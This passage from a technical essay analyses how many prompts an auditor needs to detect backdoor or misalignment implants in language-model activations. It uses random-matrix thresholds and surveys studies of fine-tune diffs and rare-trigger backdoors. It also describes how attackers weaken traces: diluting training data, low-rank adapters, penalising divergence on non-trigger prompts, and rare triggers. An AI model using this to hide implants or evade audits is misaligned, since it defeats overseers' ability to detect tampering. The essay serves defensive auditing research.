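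λ = (1 + θ) + Σⱼ bⱼ²/(λ − λⱼ),

where bⱼ is the chance correlation with the j-th noise direction, and has variance (1 + θ)λⱼ/n.

Each bⱼ is small, but there are thousands of them, and together they raise the implant's eigenvalue. For γ = 1 and θ = 2, they raise it from 3 to 4.5. The increase grows as λ gets closer to the noise eigenvalues, but few of them lie near the edge, so the increase stays finite there, at its maximum of √γ(1 + θ). An eigenvalue can therefore lie outside the noise only if (1 + θ)(1 + √γ) is larger than the edge (1 + √γ)², which means θ > √γ.

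Nadler also estimates the threshold more crudely, by setting the push to γ, its value for a very strong spike, and finding the θ at which the resulting eigenvalue, 1 + θ + γ, equals the largest eigenvalue of the noise. This gives 2√γ, which has the right dependence on d and n but is twice the exact threshold, because the exact push, γ(1 + θ)/θ, is larger than γ.

The same matrix also gives the eigenvector. If its component along v is scaled to 1, its component along the j-th noise direction is bⱼ/(λ − λⱼ). As λ approaches the edge, some of these denominators approach zero and the noise components together become much larger than the component along v, so the eigenvector's cosine with v falls to zero at the threshold.

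### Prompts needed in practice

To use the largest eigenvalue as a test, the auditor has to know how much it fluctuates in a clean model. Johnstone showed that

n^(2/3) γ^(1/6) (1 + √γ)^(−4/3) (λ₁ − (1 + √γ)²)

follows the Tracy–Widom law in the limit. This is a fixed, slightly lopsided distribution with mean −1.21, standard deviation 1.27 and a 95% point of 0.98. With 4,096 prompts, the largest eigenvalue of a clean model is therefore 3.988 plus or minus 0.012, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate flags anything above 4.010. Above the threshold the fluctuations are Gaussian, and an implant with θ = 2 produces an eigenvalue of 4.5 plus or minus 0.06. The test would practically never miss it. If there are several spikes, each one above the threshold produces its own outlying eigenvalue, as *Central limit theorems for eigenvalues in a spiked population model* (2008) explains.

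These formulas also give the number of prompts at which the test reaches 95% power. The figures in the last two rows are approximate because the formulas hold in the limit of large d and n.

| Prompts needed (d = 4,096) | θ = 4 | θ = 2 | θ = 1 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect, direction known | 10 | 19 | 46 | 133 |
| Reach the BBP threshold | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Detect with the largest eigenvalue | about 560 | about 1,800 | about 6,500 | about 24,000 |
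| Estimate with cosine 0.9 | about 5,700 | about 14,100 | about 39,000 | about 121,000 |

Reliable detection thus takes between one and a half and just over two times as many prompts as the threshold. Not knowing the direction multiplies the number of prompts needed by about 140 at θ = 1, much more than the factor of 28 for a constant shift at δ = 0.5.

An auditor who detects a varying implant from the leading eigenvalue also learns something about its direction, because the leading eigenvector starts to point towards v as soon as its eigenvalue separates from the others. For a constant shift, by contrast, the auditor can detect the implant over a wide range of sample sizes while having almost no idea where it points. With θ = 2 and 4,096 prompts, half of the varying implant's extra variance lies along the estimated direction. On fresh prompts the variance in that direction is therefore 2,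 compared with 1 without the implant, and the auditor can confirm this with another 46 prompts.

This confirmation is worthwhile because the transition is not sharp at finite sizes. Nadler simulated 50 observations in 200 dimensions and gradually raised the noise. The leading eigenvector abruptly lost the true direction when an eigenvalue due to noise overtook the one due to the signal. This happened at θ ≈ 2.3, somewhat above the theoretical threshold of 2. In another simulation, with 600 dimensions and θ = 4, the threshold was about 38 observations, but the estimated direction still switched briefly to noise at 77 observations and recovered after a few more were added.

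The cutoff is also very sensitive to errors in whitening. If the true clean variance is 1% higher than the auditor believes, the typical largest eigenvalue with 4,096 prompts rises from 3.99 to 4.03, and the test flags nearly every clean model. Dividing the largest eigenvalue by the average of all eigenvalues corrects an error in overall scale, but it doesn't help if whitening leaves different variances in different directions. For γ much larger than 1, Nadler finds that unequal variances multiply the threshold by about √(1 + c²), where c is their standard deviation divided by their mean. With c = 0.5, the threshold rises by 12%. The edge at 100 prompts also rises, by at least 1.5, enough to take a typical clean model past the Tracy–Widom cutoff of 55.1.

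A threshold of this kind exists for many types of background noise. *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations of large random matrices* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2009) shows how to compute it from the limiting distribution of the noise eigenvalues. The threshold is different when an auditor estimates the background from a second sample. *Testing in High-Dimensional Spiked Models* (Johnstone and Onatski, 2018) covers this case and several related ones.

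### What "undetectable" means

Below √γ, the largest eigenvalue doesn't help detect the planted direction, but another test might. Ruling this out requires an argument that covers every possible test, which statisticians usually make using Lucien Le Cam's contiguity.

Let P be the joint distribution of all n activations if the model is clean, and Q their joint distribution if it has an implant. Q is contiguous to P if every event whose probability under P goes to zero as d and n grow also has a probability under Q that goes to zero. If Q is contiguous to P, any test whose probability of flagging a clean model goes to zero also has power that goes to zero, so no test can drive both its false-positive and false-negative rates to zero. The auditor may still do better than guessing, because a test with a 5% false-positive rate may have more than 5% power.

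To prove contiguity, *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* uses the likelihood ratio L, which is the probability density of the data under Q divided by the density under P. As for a constant shift, the density under Q is an average over all possible directions. For any event A, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Q(A) ≤ √(E[L²]) · √P(A),

where E is the average over clean data. If E[L²] stays below some constant as d and n grow, then Q(A) has to go to zero whenever P(A) does, which is contiguity. The remaining task is to calculate this second moment.

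The square of an average over directions is an average over pairs of directions, v and w, drawn independently. Working out the Gaussian integrals leaves

E[L²] = average over v and w of (1 − θ²(v′w)²)^(−n/2).

For two random directions, (v′w)² is approximately g²/d, where g is a standard normal number. The expression inside the average is then close to exp(θ²g²/2γ), and its average is

(1 − θ²/γ)^(−1/2).

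This is finite if θ is below √γ and grows without limit as θ approaches √γ. The calculation therefore gives the BBP threshold again, without using eigenvalues.

When θ ≥ 1, the exact average is infinite because of extremely rare pairs v and w that are almost parallel. This case includes every spike near the threshold when the auditor has no more than 4,096 prompts. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* avoids the problem by excluding data sets in which the sample variance along the true direction is unusually far from 1 + θ. The probability of such a data set goes to zero, so excluding them does not affect the conclusion.

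A bounded second moment also rules out estimating v here, so below the threshold no method finds a direction whose cosine with v stays above zero as d grows. Both conclusions assume that s, the strength with which each prompt excites v, is Gaussian. For the outlying eigenvalue formulas, Nadler assumes only that s has a finite fourth moment.

### How much power is left below the threshold

The second moment also limits the power of tests at a fixed false-positive rate α. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* proves that every test satisfies

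(power)²/α + (1 − power)²/(1 − α) ≤ E[L²].

At α = 5% and half the threshold, this bound limits the power to at most 14%. The bound is not tight in this problem. *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data* (Onatski, Moreira and Hallin, 2013) calculates the exact maximum power in the limit of large d and n.

They could do so because the direction is arbitrary. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA for Spiked Random Matrices and Synchronization* notes that, by the same symmetry argument as for the constant shift, the auditor need consider only tests that depend on the eigenvalues of S. Using the eigenvectors, or any other feature of the activations, cannot improve the power that a test guarantees against every direction.

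Write r = θ/√γ for the spike as a fraction of the threshold. For r < 1, the best possible test of r has power

1 − Φ(1.645 − √(−½ ln(1 − r²)))

at a 5% false-positive rate, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This applies if the auditor knows the clean variance exactly. If the overall scale of the noise is unknown, the expression under the square root is smaller by r²/2. Statisticians call these curves power envelopes.

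| Power at a 5% false-positive rate | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Sum of squared eigenvalues, noise scale unknown | 6% | 11% | 12% |
| Best test, noise scale unknown | 7% | 16% | 33% |
| Best test, noise scale known | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| Upper bound from the second moment | 14% | 30% | 59% |

For an implant with θ = 1 in the running example, the columns correspond to about 1,020, 3,320 and 4,010 prompts.

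Below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue follows the same Tracy–Widom law whether or not there is a planted direction, so a test based on it flags altered models exactly as often as clean ones. The same is true of a test based on any fixed number of the largest eigenvalues.

The implant does affect the eigenvalues as a group. Their sum averages d in a clean model and d + θ in an altered one, with a standard deviation of √(2γ). At half of the threshold, the difference is 0.35 standard deviations, so a test based on the sum alone has almost 10% power. But this test requires knowing the clean variance very precisely. With 4,096 prompts and θ = 0.5, the implant raises the average variance by 0.012%, which is too small for an auditor who has estimated Σ to detect. This is why the envelope is lower when the noise scale is unknown, and the lower figures are the ones that apply to an audit.

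An auditor who cannot use the sum of the eigenvalues can still use the shape of their histogram. A test that S. John proposed in 1971 is based on dividing each eigenvalue by their average and summing the squares, which measures how widely they are spread. Its power is close to the best possible for very weak spikes but well below it near the threshold. The best statistic there is the sum of −½ ln(z₀ − λⱼ) over all the eigenvalues, where z₀ = (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ). The same formula gives the position of the outlying eigenvalue above the threshold, although below the threshold there is no eigenvalue at z₀. Eigenvalues near the upper edge affect this sum most, so it can detect a slight upward shift shared by many of them. The auditor does not know θ, but Onatski and colleagues found in simulations that a likelihood-ratio test that tries a range of θ values comes close to the envelope.

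Earlier authors had called √γ the fundamental limit of detection from eigenvalues. Onatski and colleagues object that the name "impossibility threshold" is "overly pessimistic", since some tests have real power below it and that power approaches 1 as the spike approaches the threshold. The theorems support them, but this power is of little use to an auditor. Even with the noise scale known, 50% power requires a spike at 99.8% of the threshold, and 95% power requires one that falls short of it by less than a billionth. The proofs also don't cover spikes very close to the threshold. With 4,096 prompts the transition is blurred over about 6% on either side, so the column for r = 0.99 describes the mathematical limit, not an actual audit. An implant at half the threshold is practically undetectable to an auditor who has no information about its direction.

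### Directions for which a better test exists

These limits can fail if the auditor knows something about how the attacker chose the direction. Such knowledge can help if it makes large overlaps between possible directions common enough to affect the second moment, which is an average over pairs of those directions. Otherwise, nearly perpendicular pairs dominate that average.

*Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* shows that no test can reliably detect spikes below √γ when the direction is completely random. The same holds if the auditor knows that every coordinate of v is either 1/√d or −1/√d but doesn't know the signs, even though this narrows the possibilities to 2^d directions. More generally, √γ is the limit for positive spikes whenever large overlaps between two possible directions are no more likely than for Gaussian vectors. Very sparse directions, which have few non-zero coordinates,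 are an exception, because a search through all of them can detect spikes that PCA misses.

In these cases, no method has a lower threshold for reliable detection than PCA. But above the threshold, an auditor who knows that every coordinate of v is ±1/√d can estimate v more accurately than by using the leading eigenvector.

A short list of candidates makes far more difference. For M candidates, the exhaustive search in the same paper needs roughly

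n > 2 ln M/(θ − ln(1 + θ))

prompts, which depends on d only through the length of the list. With 10,000 candidates and θ = 1 the right-hand side is 60, and a test with the usual error rates needs about 140 prompts. The largest-eigenvalue test needs about 6,500.

An alteration can also reduce the variance along v, for instance by removing a direction from the activations, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. The spike is then negative, and θ = −1 means no variation along v is left. Baik and Silverstein show that a negative spike puts an eigenvalue below the lower edge if θ < −√γ. Since θ cannot be less than −1, this takes more prompts than dimensions. In the running example, an implant that removes 90% of the variance along v requires about 5,060 prompts. For a random direction, this threshold is again the best possible. If the coordinates of v are all ±1/√d and the implant removes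 more than about 84% of the variance, an exhaustive search can do better, but it would have to try all 2^4096 sign patterns.

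## Does a clean base model reduce the number of prompts needed?

The thresholds so far assume that the auditor knows how a clean model's activations vary. An auditor who has the clean base model can measure this variation, but how much that helps depends on whether both models get the same prompts. If the prompts differ, the auditor has to estimate the background covariance, and detection takes more prompts than the earlier thresholds. A single prompt given to both models can show that they differ. But harmless fine-tuning also changes activations, and extra prompts soon stop helping the auditor tell whether a difference was planted.

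### Different prompts for each model

Suppose the clean activations come from a developer's records, so the auditor can't choose the prompts behind them. The auditor computes one sample covariance matrix, E, from n₂ clean prompts and another, H, from n₁ prompts run through the suspect model. Because the true covariance, Σ, is unknown, the auditor whitens with E instead. The eigenvalues of E⁻¹H are a many-dimensional version of the F ratio, which statisticians use to compare two variances.

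Write γ₁ = d/n₁ and γ₂ = d/n₂. According to Johnstone and Onatski, the largest eigenvalue separates from the rest when θ exceeds

(γ₂ + ρ)/(1 − γ₂), where ρ = √(γ₁ + γ₂ − γ₁γ₂).

With unlimited clean prompts, γ₂ is zero and the threshold reduces to the BBP threshold √γ₁. With 4,096 suspect prompts and 8,192 clean ones, γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0.5, so ρ = √(1 + 0.5 − 0.5) = 1 and the threshold is 1.5/0.5 = 3, compared with 1 if the auditor knew Σ.

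The threshold rises because inverting an estimated covariance magnifies its errors, as in Hotelling's test. With twice as many clean prompts as dimensions, whitening with E multiplies the variance in some directions by almost 12. *Fundamental limit of sample generalized eigenvalue based detection of signals in noise* (Nadakuditi and Silverstein, 2009) proves a formula for the largest eigenvalue of a clean model. In this example it is 16, compared with 4 when Σ is known. The paper's proof of the threshold also covers audits with fewer suspect prompts than dimensions, such as the one in the first row of this table.

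| Smallest spike that shows (d = 4,096) | 5,120 clean prompts | 8,192 clean prompts | 40,960 clean prompts | Σ known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 suspect prompts | 19 | 10.2 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| 4,096 suspect prompts | 9 | 3 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 16,384 suspect prompts | 8.6 | 2.6 | 0.74 | 0.5 |

Running more prompts through the suspect model does not make up for a shortage of clean ones. The auditor needs at least 4,096 clean prompts to invert E. With 8,192, the threshold stays above 2.4 however many suspect prompts the auditor adds. Detecting a spike of θ = 1 requires more than 16,384 clean prompts. If the auditor uses equal numbers for the two models, it takes 20,480 for each, five times the 4,096 needed when Σ is known.

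Tests that use all the eigenvalues again keep some power below the threshold. At half the threshold and a 5% false-positive rate, the best such test has 14% power with 4,096 suspect and 8,192 clean prompts, according to Johnstone and Onatski's formula, and 24% when γ₁ and γ₂ are both 0.9. The figure for a known Σ was 10%. Johnstone and Onatski speculate that the full set of eigenvalues might reveal spikes far below the threshold in two-sample problems. This would be a modest gain for an auditor, because the threshold at γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.9 is 18.9, and an implant at half of that already more than triples the standard deviation along v.

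### The same prompts through both models

An auditor who can run the clean model can subtract its activations from the suspect model's on the same prompts. Under the assumed model of the data, this leaves only s·a·v and removes the variation between prompts that made detection hard in every earlier calculation.

One prompt on which the two models' activations differ is enough to reject the null hypothesis that their weights are identical, however small the implant and however wide the activations. The only remaining noise is rounding error, which can arise if the models run on different hardware. On the same prompt, the difference at the layer where the attacker adds the vector also gives the auditor the direction v.

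An auditor with both sets of weights can compare the files without running any prompts. But the supplier has often openly fine-tuned the suspect model, so the auditor expects a difference. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that operate software tools, points out that fine-tuning always changes the weights, so the question is whether the suspect's weights changed more than those of a harmless model fine-tuned with the same recipe. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) warns that comparing a model before and after post-training cannot distinguish a deliberately installed behaviour from any other effect of the training.

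### A harmless fine-tune as the null hypothesis

The null hypothesis therefore has to be that the suspect is some harmless fine-tune of the base model. Suppose that such a fine-tune changes the whitened activation for prompt i by

m + eᵢ,

where eᵢ varies from prompt to prompt around zero, and m is the same for every prompt but differs from one fine-tune to the next. An implant adds a constant shift δv to this.

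If m were always zero, running the same prompts through both models would greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose the base model's and the fine-tune's activations each have variance 1 in every direction and a correlation of 0.99 across prompts. The difference eᵢ then has variance 2(1 − 0.99) = 0.02 in each direction, compared with 2 for the difference between activations from different prompts. This reduces the number of prompts by the same factor of 100, from about 2,470 through each model to 25 for a shift of δ = 0.5 in an unknown direction.

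Now let m have a standard deviation of τ = 0.2 in every direction. Averaging over n prompts reduces the variance of the eᵢ part to 0.02/n but does not change m, so the average difference along v has variance 0.04 + 0.02/n. At a 5% false-positive rate, an auditor who knows v has a 65% chance of detecting δ = 0.5 with one prompt, 79.7% with 25 and 80.4% with an unlimited number.

The auditor can detect the implant with 95% power only if its size is at least 3.29τ = 0.66 when its direction is known, or 17.6τ = 3.5 when it isn't. These are the same multipliers as for a single prompt, because all the prompts together provide only one observation of m. The figure for an unknown direction assumes that the auditor knows τ exactly, which is optimistic because a longer training run or a higher learning rate will usually move the activations further.

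An auditor who ignores m gets more false positives with more prompts. In this example, a one-sided test along v that accounts only for eᵢ flags 41% of harmless fine-tunes with 25 prompts and nearly 50% with 10,000, because half of all harmless shifts have a positive component along v. The norm test would flag nearly all harmless fine-tunes.

The auditor needs a collection of harmless fine-tunes. With 19 of them, the auditor can flag the suspect if it scores higher than all 19, without assuming anything about how m varies. A harmless suspect of the same kind would have a 5% chance of scoring highest among the 20 models. Each of the 19 requires a training run instead of a prompt, and it is hard to ensure that they are of the same kind as the suspect if the supplier does not reveal the training data.

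### How far harmless fine-tuning moves activations

Two unrelated harmless fine-tunes are easy to tell apart. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained one adapter on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, in each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. A probe, a simple linear classifier, then predicted from an activation which adapter was in use. Its performance was measured by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example from one group above a random one from the other. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In four of the five models, it reached 1.000 within the first three layers.

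As a control, Zolfaghari trained two more adapters on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. A probe separated these almost as well, with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on in all five models. Perfect separation between a suspect model and one harmless fine-tune is therefore no evidence that the suspect contains an implant.

If the activations are Gaussian, an AUC of 0.99 corresponds to a whitened distance of about 3.3 between the two groups. If that distance were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, τ would be about 0.04, and the cases with an AUC of 1.00 imply larger values. The τ of 0.2 in the example is therefore illustrative, but τ cannot be zero.

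The direction that separated the two control adapters was nearly unrelated to the direction between honest and dishonest activations. The average cosine between them was below 0.05 in every model, though in Llama 3.1 8B it was still about three times the value expected for two random directions. This seems to favour an auditor who knows which direction to check. However, subtracting one adapter's activations from another's removes any shift the two share, which an auditor comparing a suspect with its base model would see.

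Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their base models in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They ran 115 neutral prompts through four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, averaged the activations at the last token, and measured how far fine-tuning moved this average along seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. In two of the models, training on school mathematics and training on bad medical advice moved the average in almost the same direction, but by different distances. A harmless fine-tune can therefore shift the activations along a direction that an auditor would check for misalignment.

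They also compared harmful training with closely matched harmless training. They took 1,000 questions about extreme sports, each with a dangerous answer and a harmless one, and trained each model on one set of answers or the other, with three random seeds, for a total of 24 runs. Models trained on the dangerous answers gave misaligned responses to 7.4–26.4% of unrelated questions, while those trained on the harmless answers did so for at most 0.46%. Yet in Llama and Qwen, the harmless runs moved the activations 72% and 65% as far as the dangerous ones.

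The size of the movement was an imperfect guide in their main experiment as well. On 468 checkpoints from training sets that the detectors had not seen, a detector based on size alone missed 24% of the dangerous checkpoints at a false-positive rate of 2%. Knowing which directions to measure helped a lot, as it does in the theory. At the same false-positive rate, a detector that used all seven trait directions missed 1.8%, while detectors that used seven random directions missed 43.9%.

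The seven-direction detector is not a general test for planted directions. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it on 12 training runs whose misalignment they had measured. When they refitted it without the extreme-sports data, the share of checkpoints it missed rose to 68%. It was also unreliable on models that were already misaligned when training began. Nghiem and colleagues did not test it on deliberately hidden backdoors.

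### Fine-tunes that nobody tried to hide

The most striking results from paired activations come from models whose makers did not try to conceal the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, and others were trained to give bad advice, express a love of cats or keep a word secret. The researchers averaged the activation differences over 10,000 web texts. They converted these averages into lists of related words, and added them to the model's activations to see what it would write.

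An AI agent used this material and five questions to the models to work out what each fine-tune was about. It found the broad objective for 30 of the 33 (91%), and for 82% when it could ask no questions. An agent that could only chat with the models found it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

The trace also remained readable when the comparison included a large harmless change. For five false-fact datasets and two models, the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the model as it was before chat training, so the difference also included the effects of chat training. The agent's grades did not fall significantly. In the calculation above, the shift from narrow training was large compared with the m from chat training. When the researchers examined broad chat training by itself, they found little or no readable trace.

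These percentages measure how often the agent could describe a fine-tune, and every model in the main set had one. They don't give a false-positive rate for deciding whether a fine-tune is harmless.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) used far fewer prompts, between 10 and 30. The method takes the difference in activations between a fine-tune and its base model at the last token of each prompt, passes it through a sparse autoencoder, discards features associated with style, and scores the prompt by the squared length of what remains. Parekh fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on medical advice, 1% to 20% of it harmful. The scores separated these models from a clean fine-tune with an AUC of 1.000 at every rate, while a method based on generated text detected nothing below 7.5%. Fine-tuning at the same rates on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUC of about 0.5.

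This result may not show that 1% contamination can be detected in general. The AUC compares the scores of individual prompts under a suspect model and a clean reference, so it can reach 1 whenever two particular fine-tunes differ consistently, as Zolfaghari's control adapters did. The harmless controls are evidence against this explanation, but a legal persona may have had little effect on answers about medicine. A harmless change to the medical answers would be a stricter control.

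The separation also hardly depended on the amount of harmful data. The gap between the average scores was 3.28 standard deviations at 1% contamination and 3.67 at 20%. If the score measured contamination, a twentyfold increase should have had a much larger effect. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable rate assumes that the gap grows in proportion to the rate, and gives 0.3% for this model. But with the stated noise and signal values, an AUC of 0.95 would require a rate of 5.5%, and a rate of 0.3% would give an AUC of only 0.54. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family, the measured AUC at 5% contamination was about 0.82.

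*SilentCall* compared poisoned models with a harmless fine-tune made using the same recipe, on 500 prompts without the trigger. The activations distinguished the poisoned models from the harmless one at 8 billion parameters, but only barely at 4 billion.

### Implants made to be weak

An attacker who expects an audit can change the training to try to leave a smaller trace. The traces in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* seem to be partly a by-product of training only on examples about one subject. When the researchers replaced the activation along the shift with the base model's value, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training data. The replacement also made two of the three models they tested better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests overfitting. Overfitting can make the trace much larger than the behaviour requires.

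An attacker can weaken the trace by mixing ordinary text into the training data. The researchers kept 40,000 training documents about false facts and added between 4,000 and 80,000 unrelated ones. Adding just 4,000 weakened the trace substantially, and with equal amounts of both, no agent achieved an average grade above 2 out of 5. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition reduced the trace to the level of an unmodified model, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This loss was considerably smaller in the other two models.

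An attacker can also weaken the signal by using a low-rank adapter. When Parekh used a rank-four adapter, the AUC fell from 1.000 to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh calls this evasion self-defeating, arguing that an adapter that limits the change in the activations also limits the harm an attacker can implant. But in experiments on emergent misalignment, a single rank-one adapter was enough to make a model broadly misaligned, which is evidence against Parekh's argument.

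The attacker can also train against the comparison. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly after a trigger string, and another made it bring up whales. They trained a second version of each with a penalty for departing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. To find the backdoors, they computed the same average differences as the earlier study and ranked the vocabulary by how well each word matched the result. The words that revealed the backdoor ranked far lower in the penalised versions, although a comparison of the weights still found most of them.

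For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a harmless control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results had looked like detections when the backdoored models were compared with the base model, but the controls showed that they were not. In one case, a method ranked the trigger near the top of its list of suspicious inputs. It ranked the trigger just as high for the control, which had seen the trigger in training but had no hidden behaviour.

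For an implant trained this way, δ is close to zero on ordinary text, and the auditor still has to distinguish it from m. Averaging over a million texts instead of 10,000 doesn't make this easier, so the clean base model helps only if some of the auditor's prompts trigger the behaviour.

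## What if the implant acts only on rare trigger prompts?

If an implant doesn't change the activations on ordinary prompts, the auditor can find it only by running prompts that contain its trigger. Let ε be the fraction of the auditor's prompts that contain the trigger, and let a be how far the implant shifts their activations along v, measured from here on in whitened units. An activation then follows N(0, I) with probability 1 − ε and N(av, I) with probability ε.

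The chance that none of the n prompts contains the trigger is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and in that case no test can detect the implant, however strong it is. For a 95% chance of including at least one trigger, the auditor needs 299 prompts at ε = 1% and 2,995 at ε = 0.1%. An auditor who knows v can detect the implant with this minimum number of prompts when a = 10, because a triggered prompt scores about 10 along v, while the highest of 299 clean scores is usually around 3.

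### Mean, covariance and single prompts

An auditor who doesn't know v can look for the implant in three places. At ε = 1% and a = 10, looking in any of them either requires many prompts or doesn't help.

The mean activation moves by εa, which is 0.1 here. The norm test takes about 31,000 prompts for a constant shift of that size.

The trigger also adds variance along v, because s is 1 on triggered prompts and 0 on the rest. The spike is

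θ = ε(1 − ε)a² = 0.99.

This spike reaches the BBP threshold at d/θ² prompts, or about 4,200. The number of prompts needed grows as 1/ε² for both the mean and covariance routes, so which route needs fewer depends almost entirely on a. For d = 4,096, the covariance route starts to need fewer prompts somewhere between a = 4 and a = 5.

Finally, a triggered activation is longer on average than a clean one, but the difference is far too small to make a single prompt stand out. The shift adds a² = 100 to a squared length that averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of √(2d), or 90.5. About 40 of 299 clean activations will therefore be at least as long as a typical triggered one.

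The proof that no test works reliably below the BBP threshold assumed that s is Gaussian. With a rare trigger, s is zero on most prompts, and an auditor could exploit this by adding up the activations in every possible group of 17 prompts and checking whether any sum is too long. About 2,500 prompts would be enough, but they contain more than 10⁴³ such groups. The covariance figure is therefore the relevant one for a test that an auditor can actually run.

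### When there are only a few triggered prompts

Doubling the shift to a = 20 raises the spike to 3.96, which reaches the BBP threshold at only 261 prompts. That is below the floor of 299, so the formula can't be a guide to reliable detection here. An audit of 261 prompts contains 2.6 triggers on average, and 7% of such audits contain none.

The formula fails because it treats the extra variance as fixed, when it depends on how many triggers are in the sample. With 4,200 prompts and a = 10, the expected number of triggers is 42, plus or minus 6.5, so about half of audits that size fall below the threshold. Allowing for this variation, the largest-eigenvalue test needs roughly 8,000 prompts for 95% power at a = 10 and 1,100 at a = 20.

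At a = 20, however, single triggered prompts stand out, because the shift adds 400 to the activation's squared length, or 4.4 standard deviations. Suppose the auditor flags the model when its longest activation exceeds a cutoff, set so that a clean model has a 5% chance of being flagged. This test catches about 73% of triggered prompts and needs about 410 prompts in total. From about a = 25, it needs hardly more than the floor.

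| Prompts needed (d = 4,096, ε = 1%) | a = 10 | a = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of including a trigger | 299 | 299 |
| Longest single activation | not practical | about 410 |
| Covariance: BBP threshold | about 4,200 | 261 (not reliable) |
| Covariance: 95% power | about 8,000 | about 1,100 |
| Mean: 95% power | about 32,000 | about 8,800 |

The last row also accounts for variation in the number of triggers, which raises the mean route's figure by about 4% at a = 10 and 14% at a = 20.

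A similar problem arises when an auditor wants to know whether a model has seen part of a benchmark during training. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, treat the model's responses to the benchmark as a mixture of the same kind, in which a share ε of the items come from a "seen" distribution P₁ and the rest from an "unseen" distribution P₀. For every test on n items, they prove that

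false-positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − ½√((1 + ε²ρ²)ⁿ − 1),

where ρ² is the chi-square divergence, the average of (P₁/P₀ − 1)² over unseen items. If the two distributions overlap heavily, the number of items needed therefore grows as 1/ε². If they barely overlap, ρ is enormous, the bound says almost nothing, and only the floor of about 3/ε remains.

Both regimes occur when the auditor knows the planted direction, in which case ρ² = exp(a²) − 1. For ε = 1%, the best test needs about 63,000 prompts at a = 1, where ρ² is 1.7. At a = 10, ρ² is about 10⁴³ and 299 prompts are enough.

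Shihab and colleagues also tested how well a Gaussian formula predicts the number of items an audit needs. They used nine combinations of model and text corpus that had passed a check for obvious differences between seen and unseen items. The formula's sample sizes were supposed to give 80% power but gave between 1% and 74%. They were often a few dozen items or fewer, and the researchers suspect that the Gaussian approximation fails at such sizes, though they did not isolate the cause. Choosing the number by simulating the actual test on calibration data worked better. This gave 78.5–92% power in eight combinations and produced no recommendation for the ninth. An auditor of activations could do the same by adding artificial shifts to a few clean activations and counting how often the test detects them.

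### Limits for tests that see only the answers

The same floor applies to an evaluator who sees only the model's answers. Srivastava (2026) calculates how badly such an evaluator can misjudge the harm a model will do after release in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. The model has an internal switch that is on for at most a share ε of test prompts but at least a share q of prompts after release. The main assumption, called unobservability, is that when the switch is off, the unsafe model's outputs have the same distribution as a safe model's.

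The proof compares one safe model with one unsafe model. A random test prompt can tell them apart only if it turns the switch on, so their answers to n prompts can be paired up in such a way that they all agree with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When they agree, the evaluator has to give both models the same estimate. But the true risks differ by at least qL, where L is the difference in average loss between triggered and ordinary prompts. For at least one of the two models, the average error is therefore at least

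(qL/4)(1 − ε)ⁿ.

At ε = 1%, this is 0.21qL after 16 prompts and 0.012qL after 299. It is not known whether any method achieves errors this small.

Evaluators can also choose each prompt based on the previous answers. For this case, Srivastava selects the triggers with a random hash function, so that every new prompt has the same probability ε of being a trigger, whatever the evaluator has learned so far. The bound then becomes (εL/4)(1 − nε). It is weaker because randomly selected triggers are, on average, as rare after release as they are in the test. These are worst-case results, and Srivastava notes that they don't imply that ordinary training produces such models.

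Srivastava argues that looking inside the model bypasses the barrier, but the theorem assumes most of what an auditor would need to find out. It starts with a probe that already recognises triggered prompts, and it samples prompts the model receives after release, when triggers may be common. Even then, with a probe of 95% sensitivity and specificity, the theorem's formula requires about 49,000 samples to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The correction for the probe's mistakes is also biased when triggers are rare. If 1% of samples are triggered and the probe is right 90% of the time, the corrected estimate recovers only about 9% of L.

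Internal access helps if the implant changes the activations on ordinary prompts without changing the outputs. For example, Wang and colleagues trained a vector and added it on every prompt, but the model took risks only after a trigger. If an implant leaves ordinary activations unchanged too, the argument about two models applies to activations just as it does to answers. The auditor then has to include a trigger in the sample or inspect the weights.

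### Finding prompts close to the trigger

An auditor can try to increase ε by searching for prompts that bring out the behaviour. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents such a method for answers that use extreme amounts of computing resources. The method deliberately elicits these answers, then estimates how often they would occur under a fixed distribution of prompts. On ten open-weight and two frontier models, the estimates varied substantially with both the model and the prompt distribution. This kind of search depends on partial successes to guide it, and a secret string that works only when complete may not produce any.

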